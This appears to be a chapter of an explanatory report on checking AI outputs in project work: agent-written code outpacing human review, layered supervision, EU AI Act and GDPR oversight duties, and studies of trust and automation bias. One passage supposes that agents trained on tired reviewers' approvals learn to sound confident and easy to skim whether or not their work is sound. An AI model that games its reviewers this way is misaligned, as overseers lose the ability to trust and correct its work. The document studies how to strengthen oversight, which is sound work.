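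A budget is easier to check if it consists of quantities and prices. Suppose an AI system reads the drawings for a school and lists 2,400 square metres of flooring at €45 per square metre. If each line links to the drawing and the supplier's quote, the manager can confirm both figures in a few minutes, much faster than measuring the building again. The manager can then check the total with simple arithmetic.

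Like the links in Hong Kong's tender checker, the links in this budget can't reveal an omission, such as missing fire doors. The manager could find it by comparing the budget with a standard list of building components or with the final accounts of a similar school, but this would take longer. The reserve for unexpected costs is a forecast, so it is as hard to verify as the delay.

Checking a supplier recommendation requires information about the suppliers the AI didn't choose. Suppose the system recommends one of five bidders because that bidder is certified and charges €80,000. The manager can verify both facts and still not know whether another certified bidder charges €70,000. Fok and Weld make the same point with a three-exit maze. They predict that showing people the shortest path to one exit won't help them judge whether that exit is the nearest, but showing them the shortest paths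 to all three will.

The system should therefore show all five bids side by side, with each bid's price, delivery date and certification linked to the original document. If reading a bid in full takes an hour and checking its linked entries takes five minutes, the manager can compare the bids in 25 minutes instead of five hours and verify that the recommended supplier is the cheapest certified one. The manager would still have to judge whether the supplier will deliver on time, which is another forecast, and whether delivery a week earlier is worth an extra €5,000, which depends on the firm's priorities. There would be no way to verify the AI's answer to either question.

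## Reviewing AI agents' work in software projects

An AI agent that writes software produces the work itself, while a cost forecast or a recommended supplier leaves most of the work to be done. A developer describes a feature, and the agent writes the code and submits it as a pull request, which is a proposed change to the firm's shared code. Traditionally, another developer reads the change and approves, comments on or rejects it before the firm merges it into the product, but agents can now produce changes faster than people can read them.

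### A firm that doubled its output

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a mid-sized software company that in June 2025 gave its engineers twelve months to double the number of pull requests they merged. They were to do this with AI tools, on which the company set no spending limit. The researchers followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

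The company reached its target after ten months. By then, it labelled about 90% of pull requests as written by AI. Some of the growth in output came from a company-wide trend, and the researchers' main estimate is that AI itself raised a developer's output by about 46%. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers don't seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces.

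The company as a whole submitted 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, but had only 1.5 times as many reviewers. The load per reviewer therefore doubled, and the way they reviewed changed.

| | Before the target | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed with a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
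| Approved by a person without comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| Reviewed by an AI system | 19% | 84% |

The percentages understate the change because the total grew so much. For every 100 pull requests the company used to handle, it later handled 310. About 11 of the original 100 had no human review, compared with about 99 of the 310. The number with a written human comment rose from 39 to about 65, so people commented on more pull requests but a much smaller share of them. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but silently approved roughly twice as many as before. A silent approval may follow a careful reading that found nothing wrong, or no reading at all, and the records don't show which.

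AI-written changes took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging than other changes of similar size by the same author. The company kept up by letting more changes skip human review, and late in the study it began approving some automatically.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code from 224 organisations that develop AI or run AI projects. People reviewed AI-assisted pull requests less often than other pull requests, with a median gap of about eight percentage points. By June 2026, human comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of their early-2024 rate on AI-assisted changes and to 46% on other changes. Comments on the other changes may have fallen because the overall volume stretched reviewers, or because some of those changes contained AI-written code that the researchers couldn't detect.

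Many reviewers now use AI to help them get through code. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) found that 79% of developers used AI to understand pull requests or guide their review, and 25% used it to decide which changes deserved the most attention. But 89% also had to check whether the AI's review comments were valid. The study found no evidence that AI review solves the problem of having too much code to review.

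### What a stable revert rate can show

Developers usually revert, or undo, a change because it caused trouble. If weaker review had let much more bad code through, they should have reverted more of it. He et al. found that the share of pull requests that were reverts declined slightly. They interpret this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but acknowledge that it can't rule out other harms.

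An invented example shows why that caution is justified. A firm merges 1,000 changes a month, 100 of which have a serious fault when submitted. Reviewers get 60 of these corrected before merging, and developers later revert 20 of the other 40, so the revert rate is 2%. The firm then starts using agents and merges 3,000 changes a month, 300 of which are faulty when submitted. Hurried reviewers get only 90 corrected, so 210 faulty changes reach the product. Developers revert 60 of them, so the revert rate is still 2%, although reviewers now catch 30% of faults instead of 60%.

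Developers in this example revert a smaller share of the faulty changes than they used to. That could happen at a real firm if fewer people know the code well enough to spot a fault, or if developers repair faults with a new change instead of undoing the old one. At the company He and colleagues studied, bug fixes per developer grew 2.6 times with heavy AI use, while pull requests overall grew 1.8 times. The researchers can't tell whether the extra fixes repaired old faults or new ones.

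One test measured whether developers had to repair their own AI-written changes unusually often. In the week after merging such a change, developers were more likely to submit a bug fix in the same part of the code, but their likelihood of submitting a new feature rose by about the same amount. This suggests that they were simply busier. However, the test misses repairs by colleagues and faults that take longer than two weeks to appear.

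In the study, pull requests labelled as AI-written were about seven percentage points less likely to be reverts after June 2025. This means developers seldom used the label for changes that undid earlier work. The figure doesn't measure how often they undid the AI's work.

The revert rate could also have stayed stable because human reviewers never caught many serious faults, or because the AI reviewers catch as many as people did. In either case, reading fewer changes would be sensible. The company could check whether either explanation is right by having experienced reviewers carefully read a random sample of the changes it approves automatically.

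### Supervision in layers

People can't read everything AI agents produce, so some teams try to reduce what needs reading. Stolze and Strässle (2026) interviewed five software practitioners and surveyed 50 for *When Review Alone No Longer Scales*. One interviewee estimated that reviewing an AI-written implementation by hand takes three to four times as long as generating it. At that rate, three or four people would have to review continuously to keep up with one agent working nonstop.

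The researchers describe three layers of supervision. The first begins before the agent writes any code, when the team writes a specification, a system design plan, and steering files, which contain standing instructions for the agent. The interviewee who gave the review estimate also said that two thirds of the time now goes into refining specifications. At this stage, people have to explain what they want and which conventions the agent must follow. Reviewers can later compare the finished work with that explanation.

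An agent may ignore its instructions, so the next layer checks the code automatically. Tests run the software and compare the results with the expected ones, and tools called linters scan the code for broken rules. For example, a rule might forbid the payments code from reading customers' medical records. If the agent breaks that rule, the automatic check rejects the change before anyone reviews it. A useful explanation needs only to identify the broken rule and the line where it was broken. This explanation is also faithful, because the broken rule is the actual reason for the rejection.

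Tests catch only the problems that someone thought to test for. One interviewee described AI-written code as "functionally correct, but nobody understands why". Another recalled a project in which such code accumulated for months without enough review, until the team had to discard a substantial feature and rebuild it.

The last layer is human judgement, which these teams try to reserve for questions that automatic rules can't settle, such as whether a design will be easy to maintain or suits the rest of the system. People also watch the agent work and interrupt it early if it goes wrong. Suppose a developer asks for a discount code at checkout, and the agent starts building a second customer database. Stopping it after five minutes takes much less work than reviewing 3,000 lines the next day.

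Reviewers at this layer want what Stolze and Strässle call "operational explainability". When something goes wrong, they must be able to find out what the system did and why. Logs, diagrams and design summaries help with this. Reviewers don't need to understand every line in advance, but the standard depends on the stakes. A team may not need to understand a throwaway prototype line by line, but someone should understand every statement in a change that moves a company's database.

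This arrangement follows the principle that review works best when checking takes little effort, but the study didn't measure whether it catches more faults. The study reports what practitioners said they do, and one of the five interviewees is a co-author. The arrangement also wasn't common among the 50 survey respondents, who were alumni of one computer science department and answered in late 2025. Only 13 used steering files, and 23 wanted help with standards for reviewing AI-written code.

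### What project managers hand over

Agents and language models also take over parts of the project manager's job. *A systematic review of generative AI usage for IT project management* (Anghel and Cioara, 2026) groups 30 studies by project phase. At the start of a project, researchers used language models to check requirements for gaps and ambiguities. In planning, the models turned descriptions into task lists and drafted whole project plans. During the work, the models sorted problem reports, extracted issues from recorded meetings and wrote status reports.

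In the studies, people mostly remained in charge of choosing a system's design, handling emotional or ethical questions and judging what a particular situation required. In one comparison, GPT-4's project plan covered many items in a consistent format, while a human manager's plan showed a better grasp of the context. Many of the studies used models that are now several generations old, so their findings about what AI can't do may be out of date. Most also tested only prompts, which shows that a model can attempt a task but not that firms have handed the task over to AI.

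Managers also learn about their projects by doing some of these routine tasks. For example, a manager who writes the weekly status report has to ask why a payment system is late, and may hear that two developers disagree about its design. If an agent writes the report, the manager can approve it without having that conversation.

### Work from an "AI employee"

How carefully managers check finished work may also depend on who they think did it. Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Putting AI on the Org Chart* with managers in human resources and finance. Of the 1,261 who answered an initial survey, 23% said their organisation already listed AI agents on its organisational or workflow charts. The researchers analysed results from 813 who went on to complete the experiment.

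Each manager had 20 minutes to review up to five job descriptions or budget documents containing deliberate errors. Managers in the same field received the same documents, but the researchers randomly varied what they were told about who had drafted them. Some managers read that they had used an AI tool to draft the documents, others that the author was "ALEX-3", an AI employee they supervised, and others that the author was a human employee called Alex.

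The description had no statistically significant effect on any main outcome among the managers as a whole, but effects did appear among those whose organisations already had AI agents on their charts.

| Managers with AI agents on the chart | "AI tool" | "AI employee" |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of review (0 to 1) | 0.44 | About 0.37 |
| Asked for additional review | 50% | About 72% |
| Responsibility assigned to themselves | 51% | About 42% |
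| Responsibility assigned to the AI system | 19% | About 27% |

The accuracy score, which combines the share of errors that a manager found with the share of the manager's flags that were correct, fell by about 16%. The managers also asked for someone else to check more of the work. In *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee* (Dunham, 2026), Wiles describes their attitude as "it's already not my job".

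Asking for another review may have been reasonable. The researchers paid managers for asking if they had found fewer than half of the errors and penalised them if they had found more, so those who reviewed badly were right to ask. But an organisation then pays to have the same document reviewed twice, and gains little if the next reviewer also assumes that checking is someone else's job. When a further review cost nothing, 98% of managers in the comparison group wanted one.

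The result needs to be replicated before firms rely on it. If 23% of the 813 managers had AI agents on their charts, the group was only about 190 people, or a little over 60 for each description. The descriptions also differed in more than the label, because the AI employee had been on the team for six months, while the manager had only recently started using the AI tool. People may check a new tool more closely. However, the human employee had also been there for six months, and that description didn't produce a similar fall in accuracy.

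Wiles recommends making a named person responsible for each agent's work. This would at least prevent a manager from blaming ALEX-3, but the manager would still need enough time and knowledge to find the errors.

### Whether agents wear down their reviewers

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that supervising agents gradually makes people worse at it. An agent asks for approval often, and most of its requests are harmless, so the person starts to approve them without reading closely. The agent also takes over the work that taught the person to recognise mistakes. When a rare and serious error arrives, the reviewer is inattentive and out of practice. The engineering psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this in 1983 as an irony of automation, because the better the machine performs, the less prepared its operator is to take over.

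They add that poor review could also make the agents worse. If developers train an agent on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever sounds confident and is easy to skim, the agent may learn to write that way whether or not its work is sound.

Fatigue and loss of skill need different remedies. Breaks, shorter shifts and fewer requests for approval can restore attention. To preserve skill, Mitchell and colleagues want reviewers to do the underlying task regularly without AI. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, an opinion article, compares this with the requirement that pilots regularly fly without autopilot. On a software team, each developer might write one feature a month by hand. That would slow the team down, and managers with an output target would be tempted to cancel it.

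One objection is that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, while an agent takes a series of actions that the user must follow as they happen. Another objection is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues agree that these would help, but point out that a tired person won't read a better log carefully either.

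Their argument rests on earlier research, much of it about other kinds of automation or other tasks. They didn't track reviewers over time to see whether approving an agent's work makes them less able to find faults. The rise in silent approvals at the company whose output doubled fits the argument, but reviewers with twice as many changes to read might behave the same way even if their skills hadn't declined.

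### Managers' judgement and freed attention

There is even less evidence about managers' own judgement. In a theoretical paper in the *Academy of Management Review*, Dirk Lindebaum and colleagues warn of "epistemic deskilling", a gradual loss of the ability to make decisions, but they do not measure whether it has happened. Dunham (2026) reports in *AI can solve the problem. But what happens to the manager?* that Lindebaum expects it mainly when managers under time pressure ask a chatbot about a problem instead of talking to the people involved. They then miss the experience that develops practical judgement.

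Dunham also cites a survey by Microsoft Research and Carnegie Mellon University, in which 319 knowledge workers described 936 tasks. Those with more confidence in AI reported less critical thinking about its output. The survey collected self-reports at a single point in time, so it can't show whether people lost ability. The experiment by Wiles and colleagues measured how well managers found errors, but only in a single session, so its results concern effort and responsibility more than lasting skill.

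The usual reply is that handing over routine work frees managers for harder decisions. Anghel and Cioara repeat this claim, but they also call for more research on how generative AI affects managers' decisions. The claim is plausible, since a manager who no longer formats reports could spend that time deciding whether to cancel a failing project. According to HR Dive, Lindebaum and colleagues also suggest that managers use AI to challenge their own assumptions, and they expect judgement to improve when managers know they will have to answer for a decision.

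The study by He and colleagues gives limited evidence of where managers' time goes. Among the 42 managers in its comparison, adopting AI raised the number of pull requests they wrote by about 86%, a larger increase than in any other group. Writing code may keep managers familiar with the technical work, but it doesn't obviously involve harder decisions than they faced before. The median reviewer also didn't use any time saved on writing code to comment on more of other people's code.

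The benefits may also depend on the person. *Delegation and Verification under AI* mathematically models how workers choose how much to delegate and how much to check. In the model, small differences in their ability to check can lead to very different choices. Good checkers do better with AI, while others find it rational to delegate too much and check too little, even without automation bias. If the model is right, a firm's best managers could improve while the total amount of unchecked work increases.

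A firm could test both the warning and the reply within a year. It could randomly choose half of its project managers to prepare every fourth status report themselves, from conversations with their teams, while the others always used AI. At the end of the year, every manager would work without AI to review the same unfamiliar project plan, which would contain known errors. The firm could also ask managers to record what they did with the hours they saved, and have senior colleagues rate each manager's most difficult decisions without knowing which group the manager was in.

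## What European law requires of explanation and human review

Most of the organisations in the earlier cases could decide whether to explain an AI recommendation and who should review it. European Union law requires explanation and human review for some decisions about people. The AI Act, published in 2024, sets requirements for AI systems according to the risks they pose. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, restricts decisions about people made by a computer alone.

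The AI Act's main duties of oversight and explanation apply to systems it classifies as "high-risk". Suppose a construction firm buys a tool that scores its site managers from 0 to 100, using their punctuality, their reports and the results of their projects. A department head uses the scores to decide on promotions and turns down a site manager who scored 41. Rating employees this way is a high-risk use.

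### Who owes what to whom

The Act calls the tool's developer the provider and the firm that uses it the deployer. The amended text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider can build safeguards into the tool or specify measures for the firm to take.

In the example, the department head must be able to understand the tool's limitations, for instance that its scores are unreliable for managers of very small sites. To interpret a score of 41 correctly, the head must know whether it is a share of targets met or a ranking against colleagues. The head must also be able to disregard or reverse any score and to stop the tool safely.

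These requirements apply "as appropriate and proportionate", and Article 14 doesn't prescribe a type of explanation. A provider might therefore comply with clear documentation and a well-designed screen, without supplying a feature attribution for each score.

The provider must also enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias. People can know about a bias without being able to resist it, and expert reviewers often missed AI errors in the experiments on diagnosis. Article 14 sets no minimum share of errors that an overseer must catch. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, at least two competent people must normally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. This requirement doesn't apply to promotions, which the department head can decide alone.

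Oversight under Article 14 is meant to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, including freedom from discrimination. A department head who checks only whether high scorers finish projects under budget could miss that the tool gives older employees lower scores for the same work.

According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, the firm itself must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also tell affected workers and their representatives about the tool before using it, monitor the tool, and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. A firm that kept logs for only six months might have deleted those from January before an annual appraisal in December.

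The site manager who scored 41 can ask the firm to explain the AI system's role in the decision and the main elements of the decision. The European Commission's *Article 86* page sets out this right, which applies when a decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The firm might reply that the score counted for more than the department head's own assessment, and that the score was low mainly because of late reports. The site manager could then check the dates of those reports.

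The European consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that explanations under Article 86 must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. A site manager could check an explanation such as "four late reports" but not "limited leadership potential", so only the first would pass that test.

| Who has the duty | Whom it serves | What the duty is |
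|---|---|---|
| Provider | The firm and its overseers | Design a system that people can understand, override and stop |
| Firm using the system | People the system affects | Assign competent overseers with authority and support |
| Firm using the system | Workers and their representatives | Tell them before using the system at work |
| Firm using the system | A person affected by a decision | Disclose that it uses the system and, on request, explain the decision |

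The support that overseers must receive presumably includes enough time, but Article 26 doesn't specify how much. The amended Act, as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), allows countries and collective agreements to set rules that are more favourable to workers. A collective agreement could, for example, set a minimum time for reviewing each appraisal.

### Four project decisions

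Most AI recommendations about projects fall outside these duties. One route into the high-risk category covers products such as machinery and their safety components. The other is Annex III of the Act, a closed list of uses in eight areas, including employment. The employment entry covers recruiting and selecting people, decisions on promotion, dismissal and terms of work, assigning tasks according to behaviour or personal traits, and monitoring or evaluating performance.

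The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain how the Commission would apply the list. The table sorts four decisions on that basis.

| Decision | High-risk? | What could change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting a project's cost | No | Using the results to rate the project's manager |
| Choosing a supplier | Usually not | Judging self-employed people instead of their bids |
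| Assigning tasks by personal traits | Yes | Using only neutral criteria, such as availability |
| Rating staff performance | Yes | Giving supportive feedback only to the worker |

Cost forecasting isn't on the list of high-risk uses, so a firm could approve a bad forecast and lose €50 million without breaching Article 14. But if the firm also used the software to score project managers on how far their costs exceeded the forecasts, that would probably count as evaluating performance, which is on the list.

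Suppliers are harder to classify because some of them are individuals. Under the Commission's draft, a tool for comparing tenders doesn't become high-risk merely because a self-employed person might submit one, as long as it assesses the proposal and doesn't in effect select or exclude the person. Comparing five electricians' prices and delivery dates wouldn't fall under the high-risk rules. Ranking the same electricians by how quickly they answer messages probably would, since the draft treats a similar ranking of self-employed lawyers as covered.

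The European Commission distinguishes between assigning tasks based on a worker's character or behaviour and assigning them based on neutral conditions for doing the job. A tool can assign a job to the nearest available person with a forklift permit without being high-risk. The Commission's *Employment* page contrasts this with a law firm whose software scores associates on billing hours, turnaround times and responsiveness to emails, then uses the score to allocate clients' cases. The associates with the best scores might get the most valuable cases, and so a better chance of promotion.

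Ratings are covered even if they don't affect pay. The Commission's draft excludes tools that support workers without pressing them to produce more, provided that only the worker sees the results. A tool that warns a site manager about an overdue report could therefore be excluded, but not if it also sends the warning to the department head.

### Why adding a reviewer doesn't remove the duties

According to the Commission's draft guidelines, a provider can't avoid the rules by requiring a manager to approve every score, because human involvement doesn't change what a system is for. The employment entry also covers cases where a person formally decides but relies significantly on the AI's output. One of the Commission's examples is a ride-hailing company where people nominally oversee drivers' pay but the algorithm determines it in practice.

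The European Commission's *Article 6* page lists four exceptions for systems that would otherwise be high-risk. They cover systems that perform a narrow procedural task, improve work that a person has already finished, detect patterns in past decisions, or prepare for an assessment. A writing assistant that corrects the grammar of a finished promotion report can qualify for the second exception. Software that only collects attendance records into a monthly table can qualify for the last.

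None of these exemptions covers the tool that scores site managers, because Article 6 excludes systems that profile people, which means using personal data to evaluate aspects of a person such as their performance at work. The Commission also interprets "preparatory" narrowly. It treats showing an official the relevant legal provisions as preparatory, but not making a specific recommendation about the case, which it considers to play a decisive role in the decision.

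Splitting the tool in two wouldn't help either. If one program calculated a reliability score and another used it to assign tasks, the Commission would assess them together.

This approach fits the evidence that people often accept what a system recommends. It also means that firms face the same classification whether their reviewers are careful or careless, though the difference should show up later in whether their oversight works. Providers are the first to assess whether an exception applies, so much will depend on how often the authorities ask to see their reasoning.

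### When the duties begin

The Digital Omnibus, a law that amended the AI Act in July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk AI. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*, the human oversight duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses listed in Annex III, which include rating staff and assigning tasks based on personal traits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, also lists 2028 as the year the Act is expected to take full effect.

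The starting date for the right to an explanation is less clear. *Article 86* on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives it as 2 August 2026. But the right applies only to high-risk systems, and *Article 6* on the same site gives December 2027 as the start of the rules for classifying Annex III systems as high-risk. An employee who asked for an explanation in 2026 would therefore have difficulty relying on Article 86.

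Article 6 gave the Commission until 2 February 2026 to publish its guidelines, but the Commission didn't release a draft until 19 May. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026) reports that consultation ran until 23 July and that a final version is due by the end of the year. The draft isn't binding, and the Commission could still change details such as the treatment of self-employed suppliers.

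### Two rulings on automated decisions

The GDPR already applies to the site manager's score. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation can still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, the law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

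The word "solely" seems to let an organisation avoid the rule by adding an employee at the last step. The EU Court of Justice considered a version of this problem in its SCHUFA ruling of December 2023. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender drew strongly on it. Otherwise the applicant would have had little protection. The agency could have denied making a decision, and the lender could have pointed to an employee who made the decision without knowing how the agency had calculated the score.

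The ruling concerned credit, but its reasoning could extend to an outside company that scores a firm's employees. If a department head nearly always refused promotion to anyone who scored below 50, the scoring company might be making the decision in the legal sense. Courts still have to decide, case by case, how strongly a manager must draw on a score for it to count as the decision.

In February 2025, the Court ruled on what a person can learn about such a decision. A mobile phone operator in Austria had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions, and the customer wanted to know how Dun & Bradstreet had reached its result.

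The Court held that the company must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied to the customer's data. Handing over a complex formula or describing every step of the calculation would not be enough. The Court suggested that the company could describe the extent to which different personal data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation.

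For example, the company might tell the customer that the assessment would have been favourable with one missed payment instead of three. The customer could check the number of missed payments without understanding the model. But the company would have to base that answer on the model itself, because a written rationale that didn't reflect the model would not describe the procedure actually applied.

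The Court also limited companies' ability to withhold information by citing trade secrets. A company that objects to disclosure must show the protected information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interests against the person's.

In November 2025, the Commission proposed rewording Article 22, in a bill separate from the one that postponed the AI Act's duties. The new wording would allow a firm to rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision.

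### A manager who always approves

If the department head has accepted all of the tool's last 50 recommendations on promotion, the question under the GDPR is whether this was real human involvement. Guidance that European data protection authorities revised in 2018 requires the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision, and to consider all the relevant data. An organisation can't avoid Article 22 by having someone routinely apply the computer's output without influencing the result.

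Accepting all 50 recommendations doesn't by itself show whether the head reviewed them carefully. If the tool is right 99% of the time and its errors are independent, there is about a 60% chance that all 50 were right, and a careful reviewer could then have accepted every one. If the tool is right 90% of the time, that chance is only 0.5%, so the head has almost certainly approved at least one mistake.

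Other records would help to distinguish careful review from automatic approval, such as whether the head opened the employees' files, how long each review took, and whether anyone with lower authority had ever succeeded in changing a score. The firm could also plant a few wrong recommendations, as Neely proposed for medical AI, and stop them before they affected any employee. A head who approved a planted recommendation against the firm's best site manager would struggle to claim that they had considered the relevant data.

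Under the AI Act, by contrast, the tool stays high-risk whether the manager accepts all 50 recommendations or rejects half of them. The right to an explanation also still applies after a careful human review, because Article 86 covers decisions made "on the basis of" an AI output and doesn't contain the word "solely". An employee who can't use Article 22 of the GDPR because a manager really made the decision may still be able to ask what part the AI played.

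That difference partly answers a doubt that the research programme AlgoSoc raised before the Act's adoption about the value of a second right to an explanation if the GDPR already provides one. Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't provide the same right. After the Dun & Bradstreet ruling, its main use is likely to be in decisions that people make using AI recommendations, which are the usual kind in management.

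### Ben Green's objection

Ben Green (2022) examined 41 policies in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* and argued that such rules can do harm. He argued that people are mostly unable to do the oversight these policies expect of them. The policies nevertheless make flawed algorithms seem acceptable, in his view, because having a human reviewer reassures the public that someone will catch the errors.

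Green also warned that oversight shifts blame. Suppose the site managers' tool gives low scores to people on remote sites because poor internet connections delay their reports. The department head accepts one of these scores, and the site manager complains. The firm blames the head for not overriding it, and the developer avoids blame by pointing to a page in the manual about data quality. The tool continues to underrate people on remote sites.

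Green wrote about governments, which can stop people's benefits or keep them in prison. A construction firm has less power over its employees, and most of its AI recommendations aren't about people. Green's argument still applies where the firm would not have used a tool without a human reviewer. If the reviewer catches few errors, employees face a risk that the firm accepted only because it wrongly assumed the review would work.

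Under Article 14 of the AI Act, human oversight deals particularly with risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements for high-risk systems. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it, and the firm must appoint competent overseers, so the law doesn't leave the department head solely responsible. But a firm can still blame the head informally, and an employee may find it easier to identify the person who signed the letter than a fault in the design.

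### The reply in the 2026 framework

In their framework for effective oversight, Gaube and colleagues accept much of Green's criticism. They agree that overseers can become scapegoats and that their presence can create an illusion of control. In response, they define oversight as effective if it makes harm less likely or less severe. By this definition, a reviewer who approves everything and prevents no harm isn't providing effective oversight.

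The overseer also has to be capable of doing the job. Faas and colleagues summarise four conditions from earlier work by Sterz and others: the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a problem, control over one's own actions, and the intention to do the job properly. Articles 14 and 26 address power and knowledge fairly directly. They are less specific about control and intention, which can weaken when a department head is exhausted after 60 appraisals or has a bonus that depends on finishing them by Friday. Gaube and colleagues mention productivity targets that reward quick acceptance as a threat to oversight.

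The framework divides the work among people who can see different problems. Its example is a hiring tool that scores recorded interviews for how well applicants fit a job. Poor sound makes the tool's transcripts less accurate, especially for applicants whose first language isn't English, and this can lower their scores.

A hiring manager sees a warning about one applicant's transcript and can ignore the score. A technician compares scores across groups over time and can stop the tool. Compliance officers decide whether the problems that others report are unfair, and can also stop the tool.

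Gaube and colleagues also provide a template for recording who monitors what, who can intervene and how. They tried it on hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, filling it in revealed a risk that two official overseers would each leave the work to the other. The template helps address Green's worry about blame, because a firm using it has to decide what each person is responsible for before anything goes wrong.

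The template is a weaker answer to his worry about legitimacy. Members of the research team completed it for the four cases themselves and didn't measure whether it reduced errors or harm. A firm could fill in every box and still have reviewers who miss most mistakes. The completed document might then reassure employees and regulators just as the human reviewer did. Gaube and colleagues acknowledge that it is difficult to test whether oversight meets legal requirements.

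Green proposes an earlier test. Before using an algorithm, a public agency would have to justify using it at all and show evidence that its planned form of oversight works, and the public would have to review and approve this. An agency that couldn't produce the evidence would not be able to use the algorithm, whereas Gaube and colleagues leave open what should happen when meaningful oversight isn't achievable. A firm could adopt part of Green's proposal by testing its department heads on past appraisals with known errors before buying the tool.

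## Trust and performance across studies: surveys of project managers and pooled experiments

Many researchers have judged explanations by asking managers whether they trust an AI system and whether it helps them decide. This is much easier than testing managers on cases with known errors, which takes preparation.

### What project managers report

Wagan and Sidra (2025), in *Enhancing Project Management Decision-Making with Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, surveyed 233 experienced project managers in technology, construction, healthcare and finance. Their online questionnaire measured explainable AI, trust, understanding and decision quality. They analysed the answers with structural equation modelling, which estimates the strength of the relationships that researchers specify between measures. In their model, explainable AI increases trust and understanding, which improve decisions.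 All these links were strong and positive, and together they accounted for 53% of the variation in decision quality.

"Decision quality" here is managers' rating of their own decisions on the questionnaire, so a manager can give a high score while projects run late and over budget.

The same result could appear if some managers simply like their software more than others do. If this liking accounted for two-thirds of the variation in each of their answers, and chance for the rest, trust and understanding would predict about 53% of the variation in reported decision quality, even if explanations had never changed a decision. To rule this out, researchers would have to give explanations to a random half of the managers and compare how well the two groups' decisions turned out.

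Interviews can show more about why managers accept or reject advice. For the master's thesis *A Trust-Based Framework for Explainable AI in Project Management Information Systems*, Mahmoudi Moghaddam (2026) interviewed ten construction project managers in Finland. The managers wanted to know the main reasons for a recommendation and how certain the system was. Some preferred a short summary, with further detail available for major decisions. They distrusted systems that gave no reasons, and one complained about a system that reported 95% confidence when "we all knew it was a guess".

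Managers also rejected advice that ignored conditions on site. One manager's system recommended speeding up concrete pours because of the weather forecast, but the manager knew that a local event would close a road that week and make the site hard to reach. Private information like this justifies an override, and the manager could act on it without an explanation of the system's recommendation.

Several managers said they trusted the AI more when it agreed with their own analysis or experience. A manager who followed it only in those cases would make the same decisions as without it. The AI could help when it disagrees with a manager, and two of these managers said they investigate disagreements. One of them often finds factors they had missed.

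Almost all of the ten said the project manager remains responsible for the decision, and the thesis links this to their wish for explanations they can use to justify decisions to clients. An explanation can serve that purpose without improving the decision, because a client may also find a wrong forecast convincing.

The thesis is useful mainly for its examples. A sample of ten managers is too small to show how common these views are, and Mahmoudi Moghaddam didn't observe any decisions. How often a theme came up is also a weak guide to its importance, since two of the ten managers supplied 46 of the 98 passages on what builds trust.

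Better evidence about managers is scarce partly because researchers have concentrated on the technology. *Artificial Intelligence in Project Management* (Marek-Kołodziej, 2025) reviewed 118 publications and found only eight that directly addressed what AI means for organisations and seven that discussed the skills project managers need. The review left out work dominated by construction or IT, two industries that produce much of the research. Its figures are also inconsistent. For instance, it lists 11 publications as examples of the eight on organisations, though even 11 would be less than a tenth of the total.

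### When trust and performance diverge

Two of the researchers who ran the experiment on meals and carbohydrates had earlier tested whether people perform better with the explanations they trust more (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020, *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*). Participants judged from photographs whether a meal's fat content was above a certain percentage. A simulated AI that was right 75% of the time recommended an answer. For half of the meals it listed the main ingredients it had recognised and their fat content, and for the other half it showed four similar meals whose fat content it knew.

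Participants trusted and preferred the lists of ingredients, but they recognised the AI's errors better when they saw similar meals. A firm that chose between the two displays by asking its staff would therefore pick the one with which people missed more errors. Perhaps the lists seemed more helpful because they left less for people to work out.

The researchers also asked people to predict what the AI would decide, a task developers often use to check whether users understand a system. Participants preferred the similar meals for this task, the opposite of their preference when making the decision themselves. A test of whether managers can predict a tool's forecasts may likewise be a poor guide to which display they will prefer, or use well, in their work.

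Misleading explanations can also raise trust by hiding a model's faults. Buçinca and colleagues cite an experiment by Lakkaraju and Bastani in which people trusted a biased model almost ten times as much when explanations hid its bias as when they revealed it.

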